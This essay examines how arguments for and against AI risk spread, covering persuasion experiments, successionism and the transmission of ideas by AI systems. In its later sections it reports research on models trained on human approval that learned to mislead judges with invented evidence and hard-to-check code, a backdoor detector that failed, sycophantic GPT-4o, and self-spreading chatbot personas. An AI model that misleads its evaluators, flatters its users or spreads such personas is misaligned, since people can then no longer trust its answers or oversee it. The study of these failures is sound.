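The variety of arguments also makes the case harder to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They have an interest in the matter, since critics have told them that their own work will destroy the world. *Varieties of Doom* makes a similar complaint in more detail, describing doom as several overlapping outcomes, some milder than death and some worse, that people treat as one. Someone who stops believing in one outcome moves the anxiety to another, so discussion rarely changes anyone's mind. This is a fault if people use the vagueness to avoid admitting that an argument has failed, but it is reasonable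 to stay worried after losing one argument if the others are separate and still stand.

AI Impacts published counterarguments to all ten arguments. Against the comparison with a second species, for instance, it notes that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. One reader found the counterarguments consistently bad, as if nobody had been talking to good critics, and offered some replacements. For example, the reader argued that today's AI models already have a fairly sophisticated understanding of what people want because they learn from human writing. Another reader was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why. These are only two opinions, but the first is what Sempere would predict, since even people who set out to present both sides may have better versions of the arguments their own community has spent years improving.

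Readers could also vote on the arguments, and one reader was surprised that expert opinion ranked as the least compelling. Someone explained that AI experts had a poor record and had mostly dismissed the danger a few years earlier. In the experiment on British politics, however, appeals to expert authority were among the most persuasive types of argument. An argument that does well among the general public may therefore do badly in this community, and vice versa.

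### An experiment with four essays

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander tested whether essays about AI risk change people's minds. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that more than 3,000 of his readers each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names and asked people to rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

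Average concern rose by about half a point. Readers of the four essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the control, but the differences between the four were not significant. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. People who started with only a little knowledge of the subject moved by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the rest.

Alexander's readers objected that people could usually tell an essay was trying to persuade them, and may have moved their answers out of politeness, especially towards a blogger they liked. Another objection was that 1,280 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey didn't return for the second, and those who disliked the topic may have been the most likely to drop out. Alexander answered that the half-point rise had occurred within the first survey, so people who left later couldn't have caused it. Their absence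 could still have made the effect look more lasting than it was.

People who already knew more about AI risk were also more concerned about it (a correlation of 0.47). Alexander thought this was probably partly because people study subjects they think matter. This explanation is close to drop-out filtering, and it fits the small effect of the essays. If reading one long essay moves people by only half a point, much of the gap in concern between experts and newcomers may have existed before the experts began to read.

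People can select for persuasiveness only if some arguments are more persuasive than others. The experiment found no significant difference between the four essays, but it could have missed one large enough to matter. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a true difference of a quarter of a point between two essays would have reached significance only about half the time. That difference is half the size of the whole effect, and the history of the chain letter shows that a much smaller advantage can decide which version survives. The essays may also have been equally persuasive because selection had already happened. They all used arguments that people had been repeating for years, and the weak ones may have disappeared long before.

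How widely each essay spread would also depend on its length and style, not only its persuasiveness, and the experiment didn't measure sharing. One of the four was about a fifth as long as the others, according to its author, and persuaded people nearly as well. Several readers found this short essay dry and academic, and one gave up in the second paragraph. Alexander's own essay was written as questions and answers. One reader had already shown it to a few friends, who liked the style, and another was looking forward to sending it to sceptical friends.

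Alexander also asked readers about separate steps in the case. They were most doubtful that AI would go from human level to superintelligence within a year, which they rated 4.8 out of 10 before reading and 5.2 afterwards. They were next most doubtful that anyone would build human-level AI before 2100 (5.7, rising to 5.9). They already thought it fairly likely that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity (6.8, rising to 7.1). Selection for persuasiveness should therefore favour versions of the case that don't need a sudden leap, and most of the ten arguments on AI Impacts' later list don't need one. But Garfinkel doubted the leap after examining it carefully, so people who only wanted to get the argument right would also have had reason to drop it.

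Events can change minds more than essays do. Ara reported in September 2026 that public concern had grown after OpenAI's models hacked an outside company that July. One person who had found the case for grave AI risk intellectually convincing in 2022 wrote that the danger felt real only after the incident.

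## Have arguments dismissing AI risk been selected for persuasiveness?

People dismiss warnings about AI for different reasons. Some think a catastrophe is improbable because machines won't become capable enough or because people will keep control of them. Others think talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already does. A much smaller group, the successionists, think it would be good, deserved or inevitable for AI to replace humanity.

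Writers often group views that dismiss AI risk together. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists 35 objections to worrying about AI, including "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Let the Smarter Beings Win", which hardly anyone could hold at the same time. The views also appeal to different people, so selection for persuasiveness could have shaped one a great deal and another hardly at all.

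### Is catastrophe improbable?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the argument that AI poses a grave danger in steps and looks for weaknesses in it. One step is that any superhuman AI system will probably pursue goals, because such systems are commercially useful and training may produce them even if nobody intends it. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt the rest of the argument. A system could pursue goals well enough to run a warehouse without pursuing them so strongly that it would resist being switched off. If it did resist, it would face people aided by other AI systems. Its developers would also have to have missed the fault in all the weaker versions they built first.

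Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that developers will miss a fault in an AI system, a 30 per cent chance that the system will then resist, and a 30 per cent chance that it will win if it does. The chance of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 per cent. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) mentions the usual reply, that there are many separate routes to catastrophe. It also notes that some critics think the idea of explosive self-improvement rests on unsupported assumptions about growth, and that others expect shortages of computing power or physical limits to slow it.

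A related argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. On this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises people not to build a doomsday computer.

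Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint. But they doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. They point out that no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where co-author Uuk works, called for in 2023. They think the later checkpoints are much weaker, since a superintelligence would by definition outdo people at planning, persuasion and hacking, and could copy itself before anyone switched it off.

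This answer works against someone who grants that the superintelligence already exists. It works less well against a sceptic who expects gradual progress, because people would then face many dangerous but beatable systems before an unbeatable one. The disagreement is about how fast AI will improve and whether people will act on warnings, and neither question has a known answer.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used AI models to break speakers' arguments in Lex Fridman podcast interviews into premises. It also found that opposing speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, predicted that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages like a spam filter, and that new techniques will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

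### Does the danger distract from present harms?

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe how people worried about AI's present harms criticize people worried about extinction, but warn that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Biased systems already influence who gets a job or a loan, and the people they harm tend to have little power. Critics say wealthy people worry about extinction because it is almost the only harm from AI that would reach them. They also object to assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and say extinction risk takes money and attention from problems people could start fixing now.

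The best version of this view allows that the danger could be real. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, and someone who accepted that probability could hardly call the subject a distraction. But a defender of this view might reply that nobody knows the probability and that research today would barely change it, whereas auditing a hiring system would probably help somebody next year.

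Swoboda and colleagues examine a more specific claim, that talk of existential risk has already caused distraction. The claim is that such talk has increased hype and investment, helped technology executives dominate policy debates, let companies turn attention to the future, and led politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. The researchers find little evidence for any of this. For instance, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. The researchers concede some trade-offs are real, since cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

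The evidence on searches is weaker than it looks, because a rise in searches can't rule out that interest in present harms would have grown much faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Even so, people who say that distraction has happened should be able to name something that lost money or attention because of it.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, AI can threaten humanity only through familiar human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. Since we have good reason to tackle those anyway, the argument goes, there is little need to study AI takeovers as well. Swoboda and colleagues agree that tackling these failings would reduce many serious risks, but suggest that researchers who each behave sensibly could still produce something dangerous together. A defender can call that a human failing too, but then every technological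 disaster is one, and we learn little from the argument. Researchers may also have to study AI takeovers to know which failings matter most.

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's current problems has an advantage in spreading, whether or not it is true, because technology companies and their critics can both use it, so more people will repeat it than if it suited only one side. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of technology companies, has called talk of existential risk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, also said that AI's current problems deserved full attention.

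### "It is science fiction"

Most people meet these views in a much shorter form, such as a quip that killer robots are science fiction. The remark is easy to remember, requires no knowledge of AI and makes the speaker seem sensible. It also reassures people by implying that nobody needs to do anything. If people repeat what is short, comforting and useful to them, we would expect to hear it often.

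When people dismiss AI risk at length, their arguments don't have especially few premises. Across all the AI topics that Koçak and colleagues studied, pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of surviving a retelling, the average pessimistic argument would survive intact 54 per cent of the time and the average optimistic one 56 per cent. After ten rounds, that small difference would give the optimistic argument about one and a half times as many tellers, if nothing else differed. A remark with one premise would survive 90 per cent of the time, so one-line dismissals have a much larger advantage, but guests on a long podcast have little need to use them.

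A short remark may still summarize a good argument. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* tries to find one, though its writer thinks the case for danger is at least as strong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas about the future are right, and a tenth of both the right and the wrong ideas have appeared in science fiction. Bob hears every right idea and every idea from science fiction, but only one in twenty of the rest. He hears roughly 230 ideas, of which 43 per cent are right. Of the 100 that come from science fiction, only 10 per cent are right.

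In this example, Bob should trust an idea less if he recognises it from a film, even though film-makers choose ideas no worse than chance. Hearing of an idea would otherwise be some evidence that it is right, and the film removes that evidence. His confidence should therefore fall to 10 per cent, the share of all ideas that are right, but no lower. If he would have heard about the idea anyway, because researchers were warning of it, the film should make no difference.

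The same essay offers Bob other arguments. The total value of what people consume has grown for some 12,000 years, through plagues and wars, so he expects it to keep growing. Clever theories often turn out wrong in ways nobody foresaw. And anyone trying to convince him may gain followers or donations if she succeeds. The essay notes that the growth curve makes no predictions beyond 2047, because the formula breaks down there. One reader objects that no civilisation could have a record of its own extinction. After weighing all this, the essay's writer still guessed that the risk was about 60 per cent, and the arguments had mainly served to lower that guess from 99.

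Another reader replied that such rules of thumb are fine for deciding whether a subject deserves attention, but that people who have looked at the arguments should rely on the arguments themselves. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* similarly grants that the danger can look like a flat-earth theory at first glance, but says that machine learning researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect.

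One rule on that list is that only outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking are worried. This became harder to say in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google and began to warn about the danger. An AI researcher who has been worried since about 2003 reports now seldom hearing that no leading experts share the concern. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that even a convenient dismissal can die out when its premise becomes obviously false. "It is science fiction" is harder to dislodge, because the idea has appeared in films and no event can change that.

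People who dismiss AI risk as science fiction often also argue that the idea was selected for its appeal. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the objection that AI doom makes a good story and therefore spreads like clickbait. That may well be true, but it explains the popularity of films about AI doom better than it explains why particular researchers were convinced of the danger.

### "It is marketing hype"

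The claim that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful is nearly as short. It is less soothing, because it implies that powerful people are lying, but it makes the speaker sound shrewd. It also lets people dismiss warnings from those who know the technology best, which the remark about science fiction doesn't do.

Swoboda and colleagues test part of this claim. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction also increased. But they find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. The success of ChatGPT would explain both, since it attracted investors and alarmed people who feared faster progress. They also note that the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be unusual for AI companies to profit by exaggerating theirs.

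If an executive is exaggerating AI risk for profit, his warning is poor evidence. But the risk may still be real, and his exaggeration doesn't discredit warnings from academics with nothing to sell. The detailed argument therefore supports much less than people usually take the short version to prove.

Some dismissals contain no argument. Yampolskiy collected dozens of labels that critics have applied to worries about AI, including "technopanic" and "nerd Apocalypse". He is not neutral, since he wants to reduce scepticism and uses a similar label, "deniers", for some of his opponents. In the experiment on British political arguments, personal attacks and metaphors were among the least persuasive types, so if labels like these spread, it is probably because they amuse people who already agree.

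### Many objections and few critics

Yampolskiy's long list of objections fits the former MIRI employee's view that sceptics put in a lot of shallow effort. Many of the objections are one sentence long, such as the claim that an AI without a body can't hurt anyone. People who only need to win a casual exchange have no reason to improve an objection that already works.

*Motivation gaps*, written by a sceptic about AI risk, explains the shallowness differently. It also compares the debate to religion, where missionaries knock on doors and atheists don't, because atheists seldom feel a duty to persuade others. Similarly, someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has an excellent reason to spend years on the subject, while someone who doesn't will work on another problem, such as malaria.

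According to *Motivation gaps*, AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time employees, while hardly anyone earned a living from scepticism. The people who wrote against AI risk therefore tended to be angry, amused or politically opposed to its supporters, and this showed in their writing. The essay adds that refuting the case for AI risk would be a "distraction" from a sceptic's own work, whether or not the word fits public debate.

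Readers can easily infer too much from casual critics' failure to refute the case for AI risk. One commenter on *The failure of counterarguments argument* attributes 70 per cent of the case's strength to the failure of the counterarguments. But suppose the case has a serious flaw, and each casual critic has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Thirty of them would all miss it 55 per cent of the time, so their failure is less than twice as likely with a sound case as with a flawed one. Another comment suggests that good critiques were scarce because good statements of the case were also scarce.

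The lack of careers for sceptics doesn't explain everything. A reader of *Motivation gaps* objected that the best work on both sides comes from people who care about getting things right, and that many early writers on AI risk lost money and standing by it. Money can also support the sceptical side, as when fossil fuel companies paid for a polished but wrong case against climate change. *Motivation gaps* predicted that AI companies might start to fund sceptics once regulation threatened their profits. We would then expect arguments dismissing AI risk to become more persuasive but no more likely to be true.

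A better test is to pay people with no stake in the answer to study the question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. After studying AI risk and discussing it with people who were worried, they still rated the risk much lower than people in effective altruism did. So people can remain sceptical after long exposure to the other side's case, although a good record of forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to machines that don't yet exist.

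Believers in AI risk may make the worst criticism the best known by passing it on. *Motivation gaps* compares a hostile article about effective altruism in *Time* magazine with a careful paper by the philosopher David Thorstad against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. The article prompted long discussion and several replies within the movement, while the paper received a few comments. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that believers who judge scepticism by what their friends share will see a poor sample of it.

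### Would replacement by AI be good?

A person can be a successionist without wanting machines to kill anybody. She may argue that a being's welfare matters because it can suffer and enjoy things, whatever it is made of, and that AI systems could one day live richer lives than ours. Our descendants in ten thousand years may be so unlike us that she sees no reason to prefer them to machines we made.

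A reader commenting on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) also puts forward an argument from safety. If there are many easy ways to destroy civilisation, people will soon find one, with or without AI. A powerful AI would be better at surviving than we are, so building one gives intelligence of some kind the best chance of lasting, and the AI might protect us as well.

These arguments depend on whether machines can have experiences and on how poor humanity's chances are without them. At most they support a slow handover that people have agreed to. Kulveit, who opposes succession, complains that successionists often defend the mild claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then treat that claim as support for whatever kind is likely if nobody prevents it.

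However, Kulveit mainly discusses why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Two beliefs that lead to conflicting predictions cause discomfort, and an idea that reconciles them brings relief. If many people feel the same discomfort, an idea that relieves it can spread widely.

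People who build AI have a lot of this discomfort. Most know the basic argument that machines much more capable than humans might not stay under human control, yet they are working to make AI more capable, and they want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit adds four tensions that other people may share. It is sad to think of becoming obsolete, and dreadful to think of extinction. People like to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology makes life better, which conflicts with the idea that a technology might end it. A story in which AI developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good would relieve all of this.

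Most parts of such a story already exist. Misanthropy makes the loss of humanity seem less tragic. The campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals suggest the idea that favouring humans over machines is a prejudice. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and the AI researcher Richard Sutton has also compared AI to children who grow up. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. The investor Marc Andreessen borrowed from the Italian Futurists, who glorified speed and power.

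Kulveit expects people to keep recombining these ideas until they find a version that relieves the tension, and expects that version to spread without anyone having designed it. The pressure should be strongest among people close to AI development and grow as very capable AI approaches. AI systems may pass on some of the same ideas. But Kulveit accepts that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. More people tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI than to leave it to others.

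### Does relief of tension explain it?

That concession matters because believing that the risk is small relieves most of the same tensions and is much more socially acceptable than welcoming the end of humanity. Kulveit's mechanism therefore explains ordinary dismissals of the danger at least as well as it explains successionism.

One reader doubts that successionists feel much tension. They may be so used to thinking of progress as good that they never seriously consider the danger and have no dread to relieve. The reader who made the argument from safety doesn't work in AI and so lacks the builder's motives. Kulveit's other four tensions could cover people like this, but with five to choose from, the theory could fit almost any successionist. Several readers complained that such explanations mostly serve to discredit opponents, and Richard Ngo thought the essay partisan.

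Another objection is that many successionists reached their view by thinking carefully about consciousness, ethics and the distant future. If so, they may hold it for those reasons rather than for the relief it brings. Kulveit answers that these subjects are so difficult that people can find impressive arguments for almost any conclusion, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes. The first point is fair, but it applies equally to Kulveit's view that successionism is false. The second is better evidence, though he cites no survey.

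Motivated thinking might also explain these arguments without any selection. One reader wondered how much of the essay would still hold if it dropped cultural evolution and said only that people believe what suits them. An engineer can invent a flattering reason to keep her job on her own. Selection adds to the explanation only if the reasons she finds are more persuasive than any she could have invented, because other people had already discarded the weaker ones.

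It should be possible to tell, to some extent, whether engineers each rationalised alone or picked up their reasons from other people. Engineers who rationalised alone would probably give varied reasons in their own words, while reasons that had spread from person to person should share phrases and examples that the argument didn't require. The comparison of AI to children has recurred over decades, which suggests that people passed it on. But a parent's pride is such an obvious model for pride in one's work that several people could have thought of it separately. Kulveit's examples are quotations chosen to illustrate the theory, and they include none of the versions that failed to spread.

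### Who stays at AI companies?

Reassuring views about AI could become common inside AI companies without persuading anyone. If employees who come to fear AI are more likely to resign, those who remain will tend to be less worried. *Motivation gaps* describes a similar process within effective altruism, which it calls evaporative cooling. As the movement focused more on AI, members who cared about other causes had less reason to stay, which left fewer people to criticise the case for AI risk from inside.

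Suppose that 30 per cent of a company's recruits are worried about extinction, and that 15 per cent of worried employees leave each year compared with 8 per cent of the others. If the company stays the same size, the worried share of staff will eventually settle at about 19 per cent. If worried people are also reluctant to apply, and so make up only 15 per cent of recruits, the share will settle at about 9 per cent. Reluctance to join can therefore affect the share as much as resignations do, though it is much harder to observe.

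Hinton's departure from Google fits this pattern, since he left mainly to speak freely. Companies can also filter what outsiders hear without losing staff. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. If that is true, the public would have heard less worry from OpenAI's staff than they felt.

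On the other hand, many people who worry about AI risk stay in the industry. Demis Hassabis was running Google's AI laboratory when he called for an international body on AI risk like the one on climate change, and several technology executives signed a public statement about the danger of extinction from AI. Their jobs can't have depended on denying the danger.

Working at an AI company may instead select for reasons to stay. Kulveit mentions two that suit employees worried about AI risk. One is that responsible people should be the ones to build AI, and the other is that safety researchers need to be close to the most advanced systems. Employees who find neither convincing have more reason to leave, so the arguments will seem stronger inside the companies than outside. The arguments may still be right, since somebody has to test the systems before release.

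Resignations alone can't show how strong this filter is, because a researcher who resigns with a warning makes the news, while an equally worried one who stays usually doesn't. To measure it, someone would have to ask recruits how dangerous they think AI is, then follow both those who stay and those who leave. The same survey would show how many people became less worried after joining, which Yampolskiy would expect to be common because their salaries and reputations depend on AI development continuing.

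## What changes when AI systems pass arguments on?

Printing presses and websites copy arguments, but until recently a person had to think of each argument, judge it and choose to repeat it. AI systems can now write, summarise and recommend arguments themselves. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), argues that such machines change which ideas arise, how people learn them and which ones survive. AI systems can also make arguments more persuasive without being asked to, when developers train a model on people's approval or when text passes back and forth between models and people.

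### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This is a kind of selection, because the model produces varied answers and training makes the ones that please raters more common. The developers may want correct answers, but raters can only reward answers that look correct to them.

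*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two small models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it.

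Wen and colleagues trained the first model in two ways, once on general ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots and once on ratings of answers to this kind of question. Both times, the model was right about as often as before, but people were more likely to believe it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
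|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise.

After training, the first model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Because students in an earlier trial had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, Wen and colleagues gave the second model full marks for any program that passed the two easiest of the 34 or so tests for each problem, even if it failed all the others.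 The mistakes that survived were in places the judges rarely checked, as Sperber's account of checking would predict.

After such training, a judge's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose judges approve 80 per cent of right answers both before and after. By the figures for general ratings, they are 1.7 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one before training, but only 1.14 times as likely afterwards. Someone who gave an answer a 50 per cent chance of being right should raise that to 63 per cent if a judge approves it before training, but only to 53 per cent if a judge approves it afterwards.

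Wen and colleagues also tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared, but it did no better than chance on the new models. A test that detects deliberately trained deception can therefore miss errors that became convincing through selection.

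The judges in this experiment had a hard task. Reading the passage would take about fifteen minutes at 250 words a minute, so they had to rely heavily on the model's own argument. The models were also much smaller than today's. Developers can avoid much of the problem when software can check the whole answer, because they can then reward correctness directly, but they can't do that for an argument about what AI will be like in thirty years.

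The 2025 experiment on British political opinions found a similar trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, though its researchers were aiming for persuasion. Users can also reward flattery with their approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that praised its users' ideas extravagantly. According to *The Alignment Problem Is Upstream of the Model*, a second-hand account, people who tested that version came back more often. A company that took return visits as a sign of quality would have counted this as an improvement.

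### Retelling by machines

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) put a language model through the kind of transmission chain that psychologists run with people. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), the model tended to keep the same sorts of material as people do, including threats, social information, bad news and gender stereotypes. Models trained on human writing may therefore mostly speed up changes that people would have made anyway.

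Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains. They gave six models twenty starting texts and one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times for fifty steps, producing 1,800 chains. At every step they measured how rude, positive, difficult and long the text was.

To find out where the chains were heading, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

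final score = I + s × initial score

If s lies between −1 and 1, running one chain after another brings every text towards the same value, I ÷ (1 − s), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. The closer s is to zero, the stronger the pull towards it. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is then 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 rises to 0.1 after one chain and 0.34 after two, and a cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 and then 0.56.

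Texts drifted toward an attractor in every combination of model, instruction and measure tested. Rudeness disappeared fastest. The attraction was strongest when models were free to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it. Models sometimes changed texts in opposite ways. For example, GPT-3.5 shortened them, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them.

The first retelling predicted later ones poorly. Texts kept roughly their original difficulty after one retelling but changed a great deal after many. On one task, a Mistral model produced less rude text than a small Llama model at first, but considerably ruder text after nine retellings. One fair AI summary of an argument is therefore weak evidence that the argument will still be presented fairly after it has been summarized several more times.

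Nobody measured persuasiveness or truth in these chains, so they don't show that machines make arguments more persuasive. Like simple chains of people, they also don't allow selection among rival versions of a text.

Experiments with groups of models come closer to testing selection. Perez and colleagues cite a 2023 study of opinion in networks of AI agents, which found that the agents, unlike people, tended strongly towards factual statements. If later models share this tendency, they could repair some of the arguments that people damage when the models retell them. But Perez and colleagues also cite work on models trained on the output of earlier models, where common outputs sometimes took over and rare ones vanished. A correct but unusual objection could be lost this way.

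### Copying between models and people

Outside the laboratory, copying usually involves people as well as AI systems. Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026) describes how Google's AI told people in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The AI had taken this advice from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. Cooks sharing recipes would have dropped the idea after tasting the result. But after a journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, AI systems were soon citing the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue.

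*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper that Kulveit co-wrote, gives an earlier example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and companies trained later models on text that included these reports. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. This suggests that Llama learned the character from text about Sydney, though fiction also contains plenty of such characters for a model to imitate.

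Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes the most elaborate case, in which chatbot personas claimed to be conscious and talked constantly about spirals and recursion. Most seemed to begin with GPT-4o. Lopez found almost no examples before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the start of April. Users announced on Reddit that their AI had awakened, posted its manifestos, and eventually let it write nearly all their comments.

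Users also shared short prompts, called seeds, meant to produce such a persona in someone else's chat. Longer files, called spores, let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Many users posted manifestos, hoping future models would be trained on them. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, GPT-5, and about half produced something similar.

Lopez's evidence shows that users copied these prompts and that some of the prompts worked, but not how common the personas were or how much harm they did. Lopez informally read hundreds or possibly thousands of Reddit accounts, found few full transcripts, and had no fixed test for judging which relationships were harmful. People who quietly lost interest would have left little trace. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group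 these are impressions.

The word "parasitic" is also disputable. A comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may have spread the prompts because they thought they were helping conscious beings in trouble, which would make them mistaken altruists acting for reasons of their own. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what the comparison with parasites predicts, since people had so far mostly used it to describe what they saw.

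It is unclear how much selection took place. Authors designed and tested many of the seeds, and others may have become common because they worked and users recopied them. But the personas could resemble one another even if nobody had copied anything. Lopez thinks that two Claude models drifted towards the same mystical themes without a seed, which would suggest that the models tend towards those themes on their own. The seeds are written texts, as the chain letters were, so a dated collection of them could show whether some versions replaced others.

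### Ideas that ruin their carriers

In an essay about the Xhosa, Kulveit uses a comparison with disease to consider what happens to harmful ideas once machines can carry them. A virus that kills its hosts very quickly has little time to spread, which limits how deadly a successful virus can be. But this limit applies only to the species the virus mainly lives in. If a virus spreads among bats and occasionally infects people, killing those people hardly affects how well it spreads.

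Kulveit argues that ideas have faced a similar limit. An idea that ruins the people who believe it leaves fewer people to repeat it, so the most harmful ideas tend to disappear. If AI systems can keep an idea circulating among themselves, this limit weakens.

Suppose each believer in a ruinous idea convinces 0.8 other people on average before it ruins him. If a hundred people believe it at first, only about eleven do after ten rounds. But if AI systems go on repeating what each believer wrote, and this convinces another 0.4 people, each believer leads to 1.2 new ones. After ten rounds there are about 620 believers, although the idea is as harmful as before.

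### The cattle killing of 1856

Kulveit's example of an idea that hit the limit comes from what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In 1856 a Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse reported that two long-dead men had spoken to her. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, translates the fullest account of their message. The dead would rise if people stopped planting and killed all their cattle, which defiled hands had reared. People were also told to give up witchcraft, build new houses and dig new grain pits. Over thirteen months about 85 per cent of Xhosa men obeyed, killing an estimated 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least 40,000 more left home to look for food.

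The order made more sense at the time than it does in summary. The Xhosa had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years and had recently lost another war. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a ship in 1853, was destroying herds whatever their owners did. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals. Some owners were already slaughtering their cattle before the animals could fall ill. At least five other prophets had been active in 1855, and people had heard similar orders that year to kill their cattle and stop planting.

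Historians disagree about how much lungsickness explains. Peires thinks the movement could not have happened without it. Bradford and Qotole (2008), in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, trace the movement back to 1850. They translate a debate from a Xhosa-language newspaper of 1888, in which the contributors barely mentioned the disease. They also describe how the colonial authorities took most of the Xhosa's land on the false grounds that the believers had been seeking war. The belief caused a famine, but the colonial government did much to turn the famine into a permanent defeat.

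The Xhosa survived as a community and now number some nine million, although Kulveit writes that the belief died with the community it destroyed. Most believers probably survived the famine too, and they had good reason to give up the prophecy, because the dead didn't rise on the days it named. Part of the prophecy outlived the famine. The spirits had spoken in the name of Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One, and Bradford and Qotole quote a Xhosa writer who in 1888 was still promising that Sifuba-sibanzi would come and deliver the people from the government.

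The order to kill cattle seems to have disappeared largely because people saw it fail, while the hope of deliverance, which the passing of a date could not disprove, survived. People could still notice that an idea was ruining them even if machines had spread it. One of Kulveit's readers points out that this protection works only when the harm is visible in particular people or groups, and that successionism, for example, does its believers no immediate harm.

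### Would machines make ideas more harmful?

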